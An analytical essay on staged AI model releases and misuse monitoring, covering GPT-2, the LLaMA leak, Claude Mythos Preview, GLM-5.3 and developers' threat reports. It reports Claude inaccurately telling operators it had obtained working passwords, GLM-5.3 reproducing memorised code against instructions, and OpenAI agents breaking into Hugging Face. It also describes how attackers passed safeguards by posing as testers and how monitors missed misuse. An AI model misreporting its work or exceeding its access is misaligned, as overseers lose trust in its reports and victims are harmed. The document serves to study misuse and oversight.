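In February 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their own version, and said that its release strategy limited how many organisations could do this at first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. How much time it gained depended on how soon someone else published an equivalent model.

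By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet released a full-size version. Two master's students at Brown University then released one before OpenAI did. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages to replace the unpublished training data. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing power. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

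Gokaslan and colleagues presented this as a refutation of OpenAI's security strategy, which in their view relied on the model being hard to reproduce. They also argued that publishing the weights would help people detect machine-written text. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, Connor Leahy complained about confusing and outdated documentation for the processors and software he used. He had to solve many problems by trial and error, but such difficulties only delay a determined person.

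Replication also made the monitoring harder to interpret. Someone who wanted to misuse a model like GPT-2 could now use a similar one instead, so an investigator who found generated spam would have had several possible models to consider. Hagendorff pointed out that while OpenAI and others held back their largest models, public websites offered simplified versions of much the same services. One was a site for Grover where people could generate fake news on any topic.

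By November, withholding the full model therefore had little value. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the community a complete test case of a staged release. The last step was not very informative about what happens when a new ability reaches the public, because the ability was already available.

Clark suspects that the staged release encouraged replication because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published everything in February. The tone of *OpenGPT-2*, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", fits this explanation. But Clark also counts Grover among the reactions, and OpenAI had cited Grover's developers for adopting a similar staged release. The AI company AI21 Labs likewise published only a small version of its text generator.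 OpenAI's example seems to have made some developers more cautious and others less so.

Falling training costs would have ended the delay anyway. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000. In January 2026 he could train a model that scored slightly better on a set of standard tests in three hours for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

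### LLaMA

OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API without publishing its weights. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), a follow-up from the Middlebury researchers, found that GPT-3 could imitate an extremist style after seeing a few posts in the prompt, without the fine-tuning that GPT-2 had needed. The researchers warned that people could misuse a copycat model without safeguards cheaply and efficiently.

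In February 2023 Meta tried a compromise between an API and open publication with LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. Only approved applicants could download the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's terms, under which the company considered requests case by case from academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. The licence barred commercial use, partly to "prevent misuse".

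The restriction lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on March 3. People who download a file by torrent share pieces of it with each other, so a company has no central copy to remove. The link spread quickly, and according to CyberScoop, someone proposed adding it to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

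Meta approved people case by case, so it had to know who they were and where they worked. Its records of applicants presumably let it distinguish a university laboratory from an anonymous stranger and contact someone if an approved user broke the licence. The records did not cover people who downloaded the torrent, who had not applied for access or agreed to any terms. People who join a torrent can usually see the network addresses of others sharing the file at that moment, so Meta could perhaps have counted some of the copying, but this would not have shown what anyone asked the model to write. The records might not have identified the source of the leak either, unless Meta had marked each recipient's copy in some way.

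*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), a press release from US Senator Josh Hawley's office, said that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been "minimal". The leak alone doesn't prove this, though it may be true. If each approved person had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Vetting can lower each person's chance, but one leak is enough to release the model to everyone. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-2 covered only four research partners, which may partly explain why no public copy of the full model had appeared by August 2019, three months after OpenAI began sharing it.

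Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, it said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also appears to have sent takedown requests. GitHub told one user that Meta had asked it to remove a copy of LLaMA as an unauthorised distribution, and the user's page went offline. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights.

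In June Hawley and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that LLaMA was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight" (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent a leak. They also asked how Meta had tracked the model's distribution and end use, including in fraud and spam on its own platforms. Meta could have partly met this request by looking for fraud on Facebook, but it would still have had to show that LLaMA, rather than another model or a person, had written a given message. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment on its own systems.

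The senators had little evidence of harm. They reported that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Their examples of actual use were people who had LLaMA write their Tinder profiles and messages, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that its makers took down after it gave false and troubling answers. They also wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. Their examples for ChatGPT, a closed model, were much more serious and included malware, phishing and financial fraud.

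ChatGPT had far more users and was easier to use, so it may really have accounted for more crime in those months. But a list like the senators' would probably have looked much the same even if criminals had been using LLaMA heavily on their own computers.

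## Staged releases in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

GPT-2 and LLaMA could write persuasive text but could not break into computers. By 2026 some models could, and two companies responded with staged releases. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access only to selected organisations. In August the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 on its own service and published the weights two weeks later.

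Both companies were mainly worried about exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, for instance to read someone's files. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them. They also write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but a working exploit is more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

### Project Glasswing

Earlier Claude models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts when given the vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview did far better on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit 41 known vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, it achieved arbitrary code execution for 21 of them. This is the most severe outcome and lets an attacker run any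 code they like on the target. Only one other model on the scoreboard achieved it, for two vulnerabilities and with the help of proprietary software.

Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to exploit security flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of several security tests and concluded that the model was unambiguously a big jump in this ability. Some people thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model, but this doesn't address the model's ability to exploit them.

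Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not sell it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that the company instead started Project Glasswing, which offered the model for defensive work. The aim was for trusted defenders to find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe the participants as a consortium of Western companies. Anthropic later restricted a successor, Mythos 5, in much the same way, requiring organisations to register and pass vetting before they could use it.

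The partners did not receive the weights, so Anthropic could tie use to an approved organisation and cut off any organisation that broke the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, classes Mythos Preview as a closed model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

It is less clear how much Anthropic could learn from the requests themselves. A company that asks a model to search its code for flaws reveals its weak points, so it has good reason to want the model's developer to keep as little data as possible. The requests would also be hard to judge, since attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Vetting partly solves this problem because Anthropic can judge the organisation before it sees any requests. It doesn't help much against a dishonest employee at an approved company or a hacker who steals that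 company's login.

By Anthropic's count, the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of a rival's model, presents this as a head start for defenders. The figure is easier to trust than most counts of misuse, since partners had good reason to report what they found. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it. The benefit also depends on how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, which nobody knows.

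### The withdrawal in June

On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

This is fairly direct evidence that a developer can recall a closed model. Anthropic or a company it had authorised ran every copy, so Anthropic could end access for everyone and restore it 19 days later. After LLaMA leaked, Meta could only send takedown requests. But a government ordered Anthropic to end access, so the episode is little evidence of whether a company that noticed misuse would choose to withdraw a model that earns it money.

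A recall also cannot take back anything users have already obtained. An exploit a model wrote on June 11 would still have worked on June 13.

The withdrawal also did not stop similar abilities from spreading. On June 16, four days after it began, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. That made it much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, though SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Axios reported on June 23 that OpenAI had just made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Attackers and defenders therefore had other models to use while Anthropic's were unavailable.

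Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the weaker open model was the more urgent problem. He says no single hard task holds back most cybercrime, but criminals could benefit greatly from agents that help with many tasks, such as breaking into a network, staying there and spreading to other machines. They could run these agents without an AI company seeing the requests. His argument is strong for ordinary crime against poorly defended victims, but weaker for well-defended targets, where building the exploit may be the hardest step and a model like Mythos Preview would help attackers more.

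### Z.AI's two weeks

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, lists prices for subscriptions and Z.AI's API. So ordinary customers apparently got a guarded version, while Z.AI reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

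Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. He saw this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Z.AI. But the delay did happen, and Z.AI had announced it in advance.

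Z.AI was cautious because of the results of its own tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, and ExploitGym measures how many exploit tasks the model completes in a fixed time.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score | Not given | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym tasks in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
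| ExploitGym tasks in six hours | Not given | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Z.AI started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI had not intended the exploit score to more than double. If so, the company could not have planned its release around the model's ability to exploit flaws until it had tested the finished model.

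#### What the partners tested

Before the announcement, Z.AI's partners had used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). The partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. news.baeke.info (2026) adds that the oldest flaw dated from 1981 and that Z.AI kept a public ledger of the findings. At launch, the ledger gave details of 53 flaws and listed the other 2,383 as under embargo.

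Embargoes are normal practice because they give maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it. But this one left about 98% of the known flaws undisclosed two weeks before Z.AI planned to publish a model that had helped find them. Maintainers had probably fixed some already, but they seem unlikely to fix most of the rest by the end of August. Anyone with the model's weights might find the same flaws.

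This testing mainly examined what the model could do for defenders. To protect against misuse, Z.AI said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, so any improvement Z.AI made to its screening or monitoring during the two weeks protected only its own service. Z.AI acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people used or changed the model after publication.

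#### What two weeks of use could reveal

Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 as a service before publishing its weights, which gave it a chance to log what people asked the model to do that OpenAI never had with GPT-2. In principle, Z.AI could have looked for attacks in these logs and postponed publication if it found many.

Z.AI had announced the weights' release date in advance. A careful attacker had no reason to risk detection on a monitored service on August 20 when they could have a private copy on August 28. The people Z.AI could catch in those two weeks would mostly be careless or impatient. Even if its logs showed no attacks, this would be weak evidence about attacks after publication. The public assessments that followed cover the model's abilities and safeguards, but don't describe what Z.AI's customers did with it in August.

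While Z.AI still withheld the main GLM-5.3 model, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Users of the model marketplace OpenRouter had been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha before Z.AI confirmed that it had made the model.

#### Publication

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. The licence requires a security review only of very large hosts.

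The choice of hosts makes some sense because GLM-5.3 is so large. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100 chips. Most people who want the full model will therefore use a commercial host or rent a powerful machine, and a large host that reviews its security could detect a good deal of misuse. But the licence does not require the same of a smaller host, or of a criminal group with enough money to rent the hardware, and these are the users Z.AI is least likely to know about.

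### What outsiders found after publication

Once the weights were public, anyone with enough computing power could test Z.AI's claims. CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Anthropic's analysis followed on September 29. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be chance. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

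Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had spent five months defending its decision to restrict a similar model. It therefore had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous and that its own safeguards were better.

Other testers support the first of these claims. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the published weights through 13 simulated attacks. Each attack required the model to plan several dependent steps and recover when one failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks. It completed three at least once and never completed the other ten, which was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

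The comparison with Claude's safeguards comes from Anthropic alone, and its importance is limited because a skilled person with the weights can remove even strong refusals. Better safeguards would mostly have reduced misuse by people who use the model through a host or lack the skill to change it. There may be many such people, so it is fair to criticize the weak refusals, but strengthening them would not have made the open-weight release equivalent to Project Glasswing.

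#### Remembered code and new code

Irregular also found that some of the scores may partly reflect the model's memory of its training data. In a separate test, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had often seen the original code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. A model that knows the original can spot what someone has changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects the absolute scores.

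Memory cannot explain the results of an experiment that Epoch AI published on October 30. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' computers. During this time, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't yet have the update. This used to take a lot of time and expertise.

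The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to work on each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. It could use only information available when each version came out. For all six, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Z.AI had published the weights before any of these versions existed, so the model could not have seen the fixes in training.

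Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, and spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second vulnerability that had not been public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on October 27. A would-be attacker therefore needed some money and persistence, but much less expertise than before.

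Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including its developer, Z.AI. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. No provider's safeguards reacted, and the model never refused.

In October, someone could spend days building attacks on a popular browser with GLM-5.3, partly on its developer's own service, without being stopped. Z.AI may have logged the requests, and may even have reviewed them and judged them legitimate. But the experiment shows that a developer can publicly promise to monitor a kind of use and still not visibly respond when it happens on its own systems.

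### How long a closed release delays open weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.AI published the weights of a model with similar exploit-building ability 143 days later, on August 28.

AISI has measured the usual gap between open and closed models more systematically. It gives both the same tasks, finds the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's, and counts the months between their releases. The gap was 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

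The range of 4 to 7 months comes partly from two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also uses simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so neither result shows how a model would do against a well-protected company.

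These figures predate GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. This is somewhat longer than the 143 days between the two releases, perhaps because the index combines many tests and Anthropic's comparison used only one.

AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 roughly repeated it, but other open-weight models did not. In July the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scores about the same as GLM-5.3 on a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. The gap between open and closed models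 therefore depends a lot on whether some open-weight developer chooses to train for security work.

Anthropic's restrictions explain at most part of the five months. Open-weight models trailed closed models that Anthropic sold to the public, such as Opus 4.6, by similar periods, so Z.AI would have needed time to catch up in any case. Project Glasswing changed who could use Mythos Preview in the meantime. It may have lengthened the gap a little, if access to the model would have helped competitors to copy it, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that.

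Z.AI's own delay added only 14 days to a gap that would otherwise have been 129 days. Defenders who were not among its partners had those two weeks to prepare, then got access to the model at the same time as attackers. Attackers could also use it fairly cheaply. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

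### The argument over September's silence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, but people could check his prediction once the weights were out.

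Lambert (2026) revisits his own attempt to check such predictions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had made that attempt in an October 6 post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued there that people had presented Mythos Preview as a weapon that would destabilise society if it fell into the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had now reached that level of ability, he wrote, and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected a leak to cause more security incidents, but thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than create a new kind of danger.

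Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3's ability has held up well, but his inference from the lack of reported attacks needs more care. He was mostly answering predictions of crippling attacks, which would have been hard to miss, so the lack of reports in September did support his view. It was much weaker evidence about theft or espionage, which are easier to miss.

His conclusion about April is weaker. By the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3, the defenders in Project Glasswing had worked for almost five months and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers who got hold of Mythos Preview in April would have faced software with more of those flaws still in it. The quiet September may therefore be partly a result of the defenders' head start, and it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

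Some of Lambert's critics objected that nobody had predicted a true disaster. In reply, Lambert cited the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had written in April that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Wiblin's statement supports Lambert's point, but Anthropic's is harder to test because Anthropic gave no date and said only what could happen.

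#### October and November

The quiet ended in October, when developers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including one called PHP2Shell and one in the code-hosting software GitLab. People began to speak of "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft.

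On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the exploit Epoch AI's researchers built, a criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit a particular website.

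Others were more alarmed. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) compared the situation at the end of November to the first weeks of the COVID pandemic. They listed many failures, including the theft of $6.34 billion from Binance and a breach at the password manager 1Password. They also included a halt to US air traffic after a router upgrade and an outage at the National Security Agency during another upgrade, though neither of these sounds like an attack. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) blamed both the growing number of attackers who use AI and companies that break their own systems by rushing out software fixes.

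It is hard to tell how much of this has to do with GLM-5.3. One would expect disclosed vulnerabilities to rise if defenders were using models like Mythos and GLM-5.3 to search their code, even if no attacker used either. Hurried fixes can cause outages without any attack. Thieves who do break in may have used an open-weight model, a closed one or none. The accounts of these incidents name victims and flaws but give no evidence tying the incidents to GLM-5.3. The incidents are reason to think that Lambert's "more or less fine" was too relaxed about computer security in general, but they don't show that publishing the weights caused them.

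Investigators can sometimes recognise open tools in an attack. In the week that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The model's weights did not become public until two weeks later, so the attacker could not have been running a downloaded copy.

Lambert's remaining argument is that open-weight models give defenders something to balance what attackers gain. In at least one good example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because leading US models had refused to help. Their safeguards did not distinguish a defender from an attacker. However, Hugging Face was free to talk about using the model, while a criminal would have kept quiet. Public examples will therefore tend to make open-weight models look more useful to defenders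 than to attackers, whatever the true balance is.

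## What developers' own logs show about misuse of closed models

OpenAI began publishing cases of misuse from its own logs in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google also publish threat reports. Much of what the public knows about misuse of closed models comes from these companies.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score a request or an answer for signs of a prohibited use. A classifier can block a request while the user waits, or flag the conversation for a person to review later. Guru, Moix and Klein explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that automated checks on Anthropic's most capable models block requests for things like ransomware as they arrive. Tasks common to attackers and defenders go through a separate programme for verified defenders.

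Developers also find clues in an account's email address, payment details and network address, or in hundreds of accounts behaving alike. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions a ChatGPT account registered with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages. Such a clue can expose an account even if all its owner's requests look harmless.

Investigators then read the suspicious conversations, look for related accounts and try to identify the people using them. If they conclude that the users broke the rules, the company bans the accounts. It may also send domain names, network addresses and other identifying details to the authorities and to other companies. It uses the case to improve its classifiers.

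Developers also learn of misuse from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), credits OpenAI with a tip that led it to a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Another tip, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, led Anthropic to an account on its own systems that was writing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The station broadcast the material daily, and Anthropic gave this operation the highest rating for reach of any in its report.

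### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3 and what it found

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, at first to a limited group of users. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had expected with what it found. OpenAI had mainly expected people to produce misleading political content with GPT-3 and malware with Codex, its code-writing model, and had designed its rules and detection accordingly. It later stopped hundreds of users who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

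This would have been hard to learn without logs. Someone who uses a model for racist role-play may never show anyone the result, so OpenAI would almost certainly have missed such role-play when it could only watch forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse. Medical spam does reach the public, but its recipients had no way of knowing that GPT-3 had written it.

OpenAI also used logs to test its limits on how much text GPT-3 would produce at once. It had set these limits because earlier propaganda operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study indicated that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger. The developer of a downloaded model could not do such a study on its actual users.

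These findings do not establish that propaganda was rare, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it recognised, and a covert propagandist has more reason to hide than someone who wants an offensive story. The users were also unusual, since most had come through a waiting list. But OpenAI found a lot of other misuse even though it had aimed its detection at propaganda and malware, which is good evidence that its original list of misuses was too narrow.

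### Four operations found in the logs

#### Espionage with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A person chose a target, and several copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. People intervened mainly to approve major steps, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

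The operators had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It did not publish the number of accounts or how long the group had been active before September.

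Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the group had given other teams access to some victims' networks, and those teams' later work might not appear in Anthropic's logs. The logs it did have needed checking, because they contain what Claude reported, which may differ from what happened on the victims' computers. Claude had sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

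#### Seventy fake newsrooms

A French advertising agency used one Claude account to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 invented local news sites. According to Anthropic, the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. The same story sometimes leaned left on one site and right on another, which suggests the agency wrote for whoever was paying.

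Anthropic found the account during a wider investigation of influence operations and says it acted before the sites had built a real audience. However, it dates one clear sign of coordination to September 11, 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Its report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network seems to have kept its access for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. Anthropic could not establish who the agency's customers were, and it had to rely on public information to find out who read the articles.

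#### Dating apps with invented partners

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was using Claude to pose as the people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for video calls, so that doubtful users could see a live person.

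Anthropic had records of all of Claude's messages, which went through its systems, but the fraud was hard to recognise because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Nothing in a single conversation revealed that the customer believed the character was real. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention or how long the apps had been running. It notes that most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to its models, and that its general checks for account abuse often catch these.

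#### A refusal and its sequel

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. They described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the staff ran locally, especially Chinese ones.

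OpenAI banned one account and found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. It had no record of the work done with other models, and learned of that work only because the user asked for help with the reports. If the user had not returned after the refusal, OpenAI's log would have contained the blocked request but no sign that the campaign went ahead.

The case is also rare evidence about models that people run themselves. Logs of closed models can reveal such use only when the same people use both kinds. In another example, Anthropic reports that a consultant used Claude to write surveillance software for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

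#### Missing dates and outcomes

Companies seldom publish how long each operation lasted before they noticed it, which makes it harder to judge how well they monitor their services. A ban after two days and a ban after six months can look much the same in a case study.

The damage is often uncertain as well. OpenAI describes a romance scam in which the scammers seemed to be talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. These figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. Scammers might exaggerate to impress their bosses, or leave out money they had kept for themselves.

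### Why rates need a record of ordinary use

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The increase may be real, since more users were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered.

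But Guru and colleagues selected these accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures cover a group of banned users, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all users attack computers, or whether that share is growing.

Calculating a rate of misuse requires knowing how much ordinary use there was. Suppose a company bans 400 accounts in a year when it has 10 million users, and 800 the next year, when it has 40 million. Bans have doubled, but bans per million users have fallen from 40 to 20. The actual number of users has also grown quickly, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week.

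Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in December 2024, to measure ordinary use without having staff read people's conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops very small groups, because a description of a few people's conversations could identify them. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes. In an early study of a million conversations on Claude's website, the largest group of tasks was building websites and apps, at a little over 10%.

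Clio can also find abuse that is visible only across conversations. It uncovered a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did. Because Clio drops small groups, it is better suited to measuring common abuse than to finding a single careful attacker. It also depends on the model correctly identifying a conversation's purpose, so it would probably have classified the dating apps as role-play.

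Anthropic came closer to a rate for one sensitive area, biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have had harmful applications. This count is more informative than a list of the most worrying projects because it also shows how much harmless work the institutions were doing, but it covers only activity that Anthropic could link to them.

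### What an API does not record

Not every request to a closed model leaves the developer with a record under the name of the person who made it. That depends on how the person got access and on the contract.

| How the request reaches the model | Who, besides the user, can keep the conversation | Whose name is on the account |
|---|---|---|
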